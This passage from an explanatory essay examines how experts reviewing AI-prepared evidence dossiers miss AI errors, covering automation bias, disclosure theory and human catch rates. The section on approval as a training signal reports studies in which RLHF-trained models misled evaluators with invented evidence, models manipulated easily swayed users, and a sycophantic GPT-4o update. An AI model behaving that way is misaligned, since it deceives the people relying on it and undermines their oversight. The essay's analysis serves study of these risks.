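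The same thing happened with images. Shin pasted a star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the first four models to count pairs of ribs. Neither OpenAI model mentioned the star while counting, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, the models reported it in 79% to 96% of cases.

Shin's best explanation is that a narrow task shortens the answer and leaves no room for anything else. Adding one question about the nodule to an open request cut reporting of the danger from 100% to nearly zero and shortened the average answer from 1,770 characters to 189. As Shin added more questions, the answers grew longer and the Claude models began to mention the danger again, but the OpenAI models did not.

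This small study has one author and used texts built from templates, with two AI models as judges. In the main test, the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer. When Shin repeated the work-up request and had the judges read whole answers, the two OpenAI models reported the danger in about 20% of cases, so the original figures of 8% and 9% may be somewhat low. In that repeat, GPT-4o completed the nodule work-up in 88% of cases and left out the danger in 80%.

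The texts were descriptions of scans, not research papers, but data extraction is an even narrower task, whose answers are a few characters long. An AI that fills in the number of liver injuries in each group could get every cell right but leave out a sentence saying that the investigators removed patients with rising enzymes before counting.

A second model with open-ended instructions can catch such omissions if it has the source texts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed GPT-4o mini's reports alongside the original texts, it caught the missing danger in all 24 cases and raised false alarms on 3 of 24 harmless texts. It relied on having the originals, so it would also miss a study that the search never found.

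### What a sceptical reader can infer

Economists have long studied readers who depend on evidence that someone else selected, and in the most hopeful result the reader loses nothing. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't lie about them. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10. A salesman whose product is a 10 gains by proving it, so buyers infer that a silent salesman's product is a 9 at most. Salesmen with a 9 then do better by speaking up, and so on down the scale. Buyers end up assuming the worst about anything left out, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

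Milgrom's proof is short. Let x be what the salesman knows, r(x) his report and θ the quality. He never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full facts would, so

E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x.

Averaged over all x, both sides equal E[θ], the average quality. So the left side can't be smaller in any case with a real chance of occurring, and the buyer reaches the same estimate from the report as from the full facts.

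The argument assumes that the buyer can verify the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know," but the toxicologist can't verify this about the AI. If her dossier has no seventh harm study, she can't tell whether the AI missed one or none exists. If she assumed the worst about every study that might exist, she would never sign anything. Milgrom suggests modelling a case where the buyer can't verify how many facts the salesman has, but does not pursue it.

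He analyses a buyer who can take in only *k* facts. The salesman shows the *k* best, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A one-page summary that cites five of 34 studies would deserve the same suspicion if its author wanted a particular answer.

Real readers are often less sceptical than the theory requires. In the experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when senders disclosed nothing, unless they got repeated feedback. The toxicologist will get little feedback because she seldom learns which studies a dossier lacked.

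A reviewer also can't check everything. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) ask what a listener should verify when she can check only one of two facts. In their example, each fact has a value between 0 and 1, all values are equally likely, and she should accept the speaker's request only if the two values add up to at least 1. If she ignores the speaker and accepts whenever the first value is at least 1/2, she is wrong a quarter of the time. She does better by asking the speaker to name a fact with a value of at least 2/3 and accepting if her check confirms it. If the possible pairs of values are plotted on a unit square, her mistakes then fall into three triangles, each with an area of 1/18, so she is wrong one time in six, the lowest error rate any rule can achieve.

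Random checks sometimes work better than predictable ones. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a lawyer who claims that two testimonies contradict each other, before a judge who has time to investigate only one. Neither testimony reveals much by itself, and if the judge always investigated the first, the lawyer could safely misdescribe the second. With three equally likely versions of each testimony, a random check leads to the wrong decision 1/6 of the time, compared with 2/9 for the best predictable rule.

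Both rules could help the toxicologist decide which of the 500 data points to check. But Glazer and Rubinstein's listener knows that there are exactly two facts and can pick either, while the toxicologist can't pick a study that isn't on her list.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a sender can gain by choosing how evidence is produced, even when the reader knows how it was produced. In its example, a judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor must report the result of his investigation honestly, but he may design the investigation. His best design gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Half of the defendants with that result are guilty, which just meets the judge's threshold, so the judge convicts 60% of all defendants (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7).

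A perfect investigation would have led to convictions in 30% of cases, so the prosecutor has doubled his conviction rate without lying. The judge is wrong in 30% of cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence.

*Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a sender who addresses many people, each of whom can pay to verify the message. In this model, the sender's best strategy is to reveal less when verification gets cheaper.

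### Where an AI differs from an interested sender

These models assume a sender who wants a particular answer, but the agency's AI may have no stake in whether the drug harms the liver. If it has none, Milgrom's inference fails. A salesman's silence suggests bad news because he wants to make the sale, but the AI's omissions could tilt the dossier in either direction or not at all. The AI also may not have the missing evidence. If the search never returned the six studies, the dossier would lack them even if the AI disclosed everything it had.

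Even if the AI is neutral, the theory applies to anyone else in the process who has a stake in the outcome. For example, a drug company may have published only its favourable trials, or a department that wants a quick approval may have written the screening criteria.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's arithmetic carries over best because it depends on the selection rule, not the motive behind it. A search strategy and a screening prompt, fixed in advance, work much like the prosecutor's design. But unlike the judge, the toxicologist doesn't know the design. The judge convicts many innocent people, yet she correctly believes that half of those she convicts are guilty. The toxicologist would be wrong to infer from 6 of 34 studies that 18% of all studies find harm.

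An AI is in one respect easier to deal with than a salesman, because it won't change its selection to get around the reviewer's suspicions as long as the agency keeps the same version and settings. The agency can therefore test it on topics where people already know the full set of studies. If those tests showed that it keeps half of the harm studies and all of the others, the reviewer could correct the dossier's ratio of harm studies to other studies from 6:28 to 12:28. But the rates may differ for a new drug, and she can't learn them from the dossier.

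## Why experts accept wrong AI output

The toxicologist can't find a missing study by reading her dossier, but she could find many other errors, such as a wrong injury count. Experts still accept many errors that they know enough to recognise. Most of the evidence comes from medical diagnosis, where a doctor sees a case together with an AI's answer. Reviewing a dossier is a different task, but it involves much the same choice between checking an answer and accepting it.

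### How far experts follow wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do after breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system look reliable. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

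| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the five most experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the study.

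One weakness of the study is that the researchers made up the suggestions instead of using a real AI system. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use and that no patient depended on the readings. Sánchez concludes that the study shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening. According to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers also acknowledged that they never had the radiologists read the images without suggestions. If the 12 images with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, the radiologists would have done worse on them anyway.

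Two smaller studies compare readers with and without AI. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both with and without AI. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% alone and 39% with AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans under both conditions. When the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 without AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Long experience may protect against some wrong advice, though 30 readings per group is limited evidence.

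Training is a common remedy. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases.

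Three blinded physicians scored the answers on the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

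The 14-point drop in scores probably understates the effect of a bad recommendation. The scores cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the other three were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was presumably larger still among those who read the bad advice.

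Like the mammography study, this trial included far more errors than a good system makes, and its patients were fictional. It also had no group of untrained physicians, as Sánchez notes, so its results can't show whether the course reduced the problem. They do show that these physicians were still vulnerable to AI errors after 20 hours of training.

### Attention moves elsewhere

People who rely on an automated aid tend to look less carefully at what it covers. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on this and concluded that complacency occurs when someone has several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention. A toxicologist reviewing an AI-prepared dossier works under these conditions when she also has a meeting to prepare and three other files on her desk.

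*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a test in which 80 students in a simulated cockpit followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events needing a response, but it stayed silent for six events out of 100. The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The aid still improved their total score because it helped with most of the other events.

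The students' tracking did not improve, as it should have if they had shifted their attention to the joystick. They also reported putting in as much effort as the others. They may have let the aid decide when to look at the gauges. The eye-tracking study of mammograms fits this explanation. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked less often and for less time at cancers the AI had not flagged.

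A dossier that highlights 20 uncertain data points could have the same effect. The highlights would help the toxicologist with those 20, but she might look less closely at the other 480.

### Checking takes time and seldom finds anything

If the toxicologist spends two minutes checking each data point and 14% are wrong, she finds an error about every 14 minutes. At GPT-5.5's error rate of 4.3%, she finds one about every 47 minutes, and most of those errors won't change the conclusion. Skipping any one check is probably reasonable, but after many skipped checks her signature gives little assurance that the dossier is accurate.

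Some AI output is also harder to check than other output. Sánchez points out that a doctor performing a colonoscopy can easily inspect a spot that the AI flags, while checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI helps more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, but no trial has tested the idea. By the same reasoning, a quality rating or draft conclusion in a dossier would be harder to check than a copied number.

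An explanation may make an answer easier to check by showing where the reasoning fails. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists and 20 cases. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats. The researchers counted a radiologist as following the advice if the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's.

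| Format of GPT-4's answer | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists followed it when correct | Radiologists followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also correct. The figures for the five-item list refer to its first diagnosis. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI.

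The result is uncertain because GPT-4 made only four to seven mistakes per format, and not always on the same cases. A radiologist could also reach the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 independently. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage. It also did no better than a bare diagnosis at preventing wrong acceptances.

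People follow wrong advice even when checking it takes almost no effort. In Skitka's cockpit test, the aid gave six instructions that contradicted the gauges or map on the same screen. The students knew that those instruments were always accurate and that the aid was not, but they followed 3.92 of the six on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%, so asking experts to trust AI less may do little.

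### The first answer shapes the next one

Anchoring is the tendency to keep later judgements close to the first answer one sees. The toxicologist reads the draft conclusion, "no sign of liver harm", and then reads the studies with it in mind. An ambiguous rise in liver enzymes may look like noise to her, though she might have followed it up if she had seen it before the draft.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) studied 70 physicians who diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it afterwards. Anchoring could explain this, because people who anchor on an early answer do better when that answer is usually right. The experiment did not separate anchoring from other effects,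 such as having more time to consider the AI's suggestions.

The AI also anchored on the physician's answer when it received that answer first, even though Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, and 3% when it hadn't. If the toxicologist tells the AI what she thinks before asking for a second opinion, she may largely get her own opinion back and take it as confirmation.

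Wrong advice seems to sway experts regardless of whether it comes from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as either an AI's or a human expert's, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. A human assistant's wrong dossier could therefore mislead the toxicologist too, although an assistant would probably prepare far fewer of them.

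### Good prose hides the difference

A language model's sentences are usually just as clear when they are wrong, so its draft often gives the expert no sign of where the errors are. A human assistant confused by the evidence might leave a gap, a question mark or a clumsy sentence, and the reader would know where to look.

Sánchez calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. A study by Spitzer and colleagues comes close. When GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed the diagnosis 90.8% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94.0% if it was flawed. Either they didn't notice the flaws or they had other grounds for the diagnosis, and in both cases the presence of reasoning is weak evidence that anyone has checked it.

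Layout can also make AI output more convincing. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list of five diagnoses did badly because lists look complete. They cite older research in which people failed to notice that important branches were missing from fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. A table of 34 studies with no empty cells may also look complete.

AI output can also raise an expert's confidence without giving them a new reason for it. Nearly all the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial said seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their own diagnoses. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a rating, they often said the AI had drawn their attention to something they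 had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

Explicit warnings may help experts notice some of the errors that fluent text hides. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained planted errors in three of them. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy, along with a score and a coloured traffic light that three other language models generated for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic lights, and the accuracy of the traffic lights depends on the models that generate them.

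### Short time and rare errors

Time pressure seems to worsen automation bias more than it causes it. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the experts rely more heavily on bad advice when they did follow it. Spitzer and colleagues set no upper time limit, and their radiologists still accepted many wrong diagnoses. Giving the toxicologist a second afternoon would help her check more data points, but it might not change how she reads the draft conclusion.

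Errors can be harder to catch when they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for a tool in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When "nothing here" is nearly always the right answer, people start giving it sooner. Researchers call the rise in misses the low-prevalence effect, and it worries those who study airport security and cancer screening.

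Wrong advice was more common in the expert trials than it would be from a modern system, which is the usual criticism of them. It made up 30% of the main mammography test and half of the cases in the flawed-advice group of Qazi and colleagues' trial. But people who keep meeting errors have reason to stay alert, so the trials may understate the share of errors that reviewers accept when errors are rare. The students in Skitka's study followed about 65% of the wrong instructions from an aid that was right 94% of the time.

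It is uncertain whether the effect carries over from pictures to evidence tables, because a toxicologist compares a number with a source rather than scanning a scene for an object. If it does, each improvement in the AI would reduce the number of errors in the dossier but also the toxicologist's chance of catching any one of them. Suppose the AI makes 70 errors and she catches half, leaving 35. If a better AI makes 22 and she catches a quarter, about 16 remain. The dossier has improved, but her review now removes about 6 errors instead of 35.

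### Whether accountability helps

Signing a document is supposed to make people careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested this idea with students in a simulated cockpit. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

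The result for professionals is less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline-style scenarios to pilots trained on highly automated cockpits. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did double-check the automation more, but they may just have been more careful people. Professional pilots might also feel accountable already, so an experimenter could add little. The same could be true of a toxicologist who has signed evidence dossiers for 20 years.

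Accountability can backfire by making people defer more to AI. Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, cites an experiment by Van Dongen and Van Maanen in which people who felt more responsible for an outcome relied more on an algorithm's decisions than on their own. A worried expert might do the same, because following the official system is easier to defend than wrongly overruling it.

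What the person is accountable *for* probably matters most. Students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment did better when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance. An agency that counts how many dossiers the toxicologist clears each month also makes her accountable, but rewards her for signing.

### When approval is the training signal

The way a model is trained can also make its errors more convincing to experts. Developers often train language models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If the people can't recognise a wrong answer, this training rewards convincing errors as well as correct answers.

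*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators had a few minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or written a correct computer program. The training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Although nobody had instructed them to deceive, some of the trained models invented supporting evidence or wrote programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed more thorough ones.

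The evaluators worked under tight time limits, and the models are old by 2026 standards. Developers also use other signals, such as automatic tests of whether a program works, which persuasive writing can't influence. Later work nevertheless found a similar problem. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Adding safety training or an AI judge helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

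A milder version has occurred in a real product. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Sign-offs would make a tempting training signal for an agency because they come from experts and cost nothing extra to collect. Take the toxicologist who would sign 98 of every 100 sound dossiers and 95 of every 100 with a material error, and suppose that 20% of dossiers contain one. Her approval rate is

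0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 95% = 97.4%.

The rate would rise to 98% if the AI stopped making material errors, but also if it kept making them and learned to present flawed dossiers as convincingly as sound ones. Both outcomes earn the same reward, so training would favour whichever was easier to learn. In the second case, her review would be worse than uninformative, because the system would have adapted to the errors she tends to miss.

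An agency can avoid some of this problem by training the AI on checked facts instead of experts' signatures. But even without retraining, the agency could gradually recreate it by choosing products based on how often experts approve their dossiers.

### Losing the skill to check

An expert who relies on AI for years may become less able to notice its mistakes. The only direct evidence Sánchez found is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies at four Polish centres, where doctors had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The study compared colonoscopies performed *without* AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

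The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for other factors. But the study was not randomised, so the kinds of patients who had colonoscopies without the AI may have changed once it was available, and the season or workload may also have changed. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They might instead have become less vigilant because they expected the AI to spot problems, and that would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

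The AI seems useful in this field. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez also describes, computer assistance raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital could therefore benefit from using AI and still be worse off on days when it isn't working.

Macnamara extends the concern to evidence synthesis in a commentary with no new data. She argues that relying on AI may weaken people's skills even when they work without it, which would make them worse at evaluating the AI. She also thinks the bias may grow as the AI takes over more of the reading. An AI that highlights a passage already steers researchers away from the rest of the paper, and they don't read the paper at all if the AI extracts the number for them.

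For dossiers, the greater risk may be that new reviewers never acquire the skill. A toxicologist who spent years filling in dossier tables knows from that work that standard errors often end up in the wrong column. A successor who has only reviewed finished tables may not think to check for that mistake.

### When experts reject correct advice

Experts also fail to use correct AI output. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians on difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have done much better by copying its answers.

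The trial did not establish why they gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or they may have asked the model poor questions and never seen its best answers. In Everett and colleagues' trial, a structured process showed every physician the AI's full analysis, and scores rose from 75% with conventional resources to between 82% and 85%. Among physicians who gave their own answer first, seeing the AI's analysis improved the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

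Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use good automated advice. Medical Economics (2026) reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic find it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Macnamara notes that people with more expertise in a field tend to rely less on decision aids, and that clear, objective criteria for judging an answer reduce aversion. These findings suggest that experts are more likely to reject advice when they already hold a firm view. They seem more likely to accept bad advice when they have no view yet, the output looks routine and checking it is tedious, as is the case for most of a dossier's 500 data points.

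Which mistake is more common also depends on how good the AI is. Call its accuracy q, the share of its wrong answers that experts accept A, and the share of its right answers that they reject R. Wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections when

(1 − q) × A > q × R.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning accepted about 30% of the AI's wrong answers (A) and rejected about 9% of its correct ones (R). At those rates, the two mistakes are equally common when the AI is right about 77% of the time, close to GPT-4's actual 80%. With the list of five diagnoses, wrong acceptances were clearly more common, occurring in 22 to 28 of every 100 cases, compared with 8 to 16 for wrong rejections.

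With a better AI, the toxicologist would instead doubt more right values than she accepted wrong ones. If 4.3% of the 500 data points in a dossier were wrong, and she accepted the same share of wrong values and doubted the same share of right ones as before, she would accept about 6 wrong values and doubt about 43 right ones. She could well accept a larger share of the wrong values, since errors would be rare and she would check few of the values.

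The two mistakes don't do equal harm, however. A doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis may treat the patient for the wrong disease, but when the toxicologist doubts a correct number, she can check it against the paper in two minutes. Checking 43 needless doubts would take her about an hour and a half, while accepting a single wrong number could change the conclusion on the drug. She has no such quick check for quality ratings and draft conclusions, and if she wrongly overrules the AI on whether a study is sound, she may remove good evidence from the file.

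## How many AI errors human checkers catch

A checker's catch rate is the share of errors she finds. Suppose the AI made 70 errors in the toxicologist's 500 data points. Her review would help a lot if she found 60 of them, but very little if she found 7. There are few direct measurements of catch rates for AI-prepared evidence, so it helps to look first at how well people catch errors in each other's work.

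### Checking human work

Cochrane requires two reviewers to extract outcome data independently for a systematic review, according to the study protocol *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026). When time or money is short, one person may extract the data and another check it against the paper. The toxicologist's check follows this second pattern, with an AI doing the extraction.

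Two people miss much less than one if they make different mistakes. If each of two screeners misses 10% of the relevant studies and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1% of those studies (0.1 × 0.1). Real pairs probably do worse, because a vague abstract can mislead both screeners. A checker who has already seen the first person's answer is even less independent.

The numbers for journal peer review are firmer, because researchers have tested it by deliberately adding errors to papers and counting how many the reviewers find. Schroter and colleagues added nine major and five minor errors to each of three reports of randomised trials and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, 418 to 522 reviewers read each paper. On average, they found 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or 29% to 33%.

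Some of these reviewers were much better than others. They caught an average of 2.58 of the nine errors, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of spotting each error, the standard deviation would have been only about √(9 × 0.29 × 0.71) = 1.4. When only one expert signs off on a dossier, the number of errors caught therefore depends partly on who that expert is. It is unclear whether training would narrow this gap, since *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes mixed results from trials of ways to improve peer review. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites another study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

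The lowest figure comes from an experiment at a major machine-learning conference, in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions the result, and *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity* (Makkuni, 2025) gives more detail from a talk by Shah, whose team ran the experiment. The team planted errors in three papers: one blatant, one less apparent and one extremely subtle. For the blatant error, 54 reviewers made no comment on the section that contained it, 19 thought the section was sound, and one wrote "this looks really fishy". These add up to 74, which leaves five reviewers unaccounted for. The result covers only one error in one paper, and reviewers might have caught a different error more often.

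Reviewers also seem to miss most serious flaws that nobody planted. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, gives human reviewers an average score of 0.30 to 0.33 for identifying critical flaws in submissions to three recent machine-learning conferences. The AI reviewer DeepReview scored 0.31 to 0.38, which was not significantly different. These scores are less certain than the results with seeded errors because a real submission doesn't come with a definitive list of its flaws.

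Other AI systems have caught more. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information from the paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system could have scored well partly by flagging everything. The papers and errors also differ from those in the *BMJ* study, so the results can't be compared directly with those of human reviewers.

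Peer review is an imperfect guide to the toxicologist's task. She can check a data point against the paper it came from, whereas a peer reviewer judges whether a paper deserves publication and usually can't check its numbers against the original patient records. She should therefore catch a larger share of errors in copied numbers than peer reviewers catch of flaws in general.

### Checking AI values against a source table

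Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran the experiment closest to her task. They had 2,784 people check values that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables, each with the AI's value displayed above it, and had to say whether that value was correct. One such value was 533 for a company's 2020 "Scope 3" emissions, which come from its value chain rather than from its own operations or the electricity it buys. The screen also listed rules for a valid figure, such as that it must cover the whole company.

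The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, without using an AI, and copied the kinds of errors that language models had made on similar tables. They therefore knew which suggestions were wrong.

The participants were American crowdworkers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, rather than experts. They had completed a median of 523 online tasks but probably knew little about emissions accounting.

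Beck and colleagues varied three conditions at random:

- whether the AI's values for the first three tables were all correct or all wrong
- whether anyone who flagged a value as wrong also had to type in the right one
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95.

The researchers then measured performance on the remaining seven tables, four of which contained a wrong value. People caught some types of error much more often than others.

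| Error in the AI's value | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number, such as one with confused digits | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or scope | About 77% |
| Number that breaks the rules on what counts | 31% |

Beck and colleagues don't give an overall catch rate. If the four wrong values were one misspelling, one wrong year, one wrong scope and one broken rule, the average catch rate would be about 67%.

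Participants could catch the first two types of error just by reading the table, but they had to understand the rules to catch the third. An expert should do better on the third type because the crowdworkers lacked the knowledge it requires. The toxicologist would know that a liver injury count from patients on twice the approved dose doesn't belong in her table, though a crowdworker might not. But the experiment included no experts, so we can only guess how much better they would do.

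The study also had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it is hard to tell how much of the 69% miss rate on the third type comes from automation bias and how much from the difficulty of the rules. One table suggests that difficulty matters a lot. The AI's value for BlackBerry was correct, but only 21% of participants got it right, even though they could have done so by simply trusting the AI. Recognising that the value was correct required knowing that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity.

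People who had just seen three wrong values were no better at catching later errors than people who had seen three correct ones. Perhaps three tables are too few to change people's opinion of AI. The bonus made no meaningful difference either, though it was small and most people had no chance of winning it.

People who had to type in the right value when they flagged an error flagged fewer values and accepted more wrong ones, presumably because accepting was less work. They also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy was no lower. It was slightly higher in a simple comparison (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors.

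Accuracy is a poor way to choose a review form for a dossier, because it counts doubting a correct value as heavily as accepting a wrong one. An agency that compared two forms by accuracy alone could pick the one that lets more errors through. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct those that the first group flags, so that finding an error doesn't create more work for the person who finds it.

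People's prior attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of their performance. At least a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who were sceptical caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. This pattern held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. It is only a correlation, and sceptics may simply be more careful people. But agencies should probably worry about it, because the staff who volunteer to work with an AI system are likely to be the ones who like AI.

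People spent an average of 54 seconds on a screen when the AI's value was wrong and 55 when it was right. They also averaged 55 seconds whether their own answer was right or wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on time stamps. These could expose someone who never looked, but in this experiment they would not have distinguished people who caught an error from those who missed it.

Because reviewers catch some types of error more often than others, their overall catch rate can fall when the AI improves, even if they are just as good at spotting each type. Suppose a dossier contains 50 copying errors, of which the reviewer catches 80%, and 20 errors of interpretation, of which she catches 31%. She finds about 46 of the 70, or 66%. If a newer model makes only 7 copying errors and 15 errors of interpretation, she finds about 10 of the 22, or 47%.

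### AI extraction with a human check in live reviews

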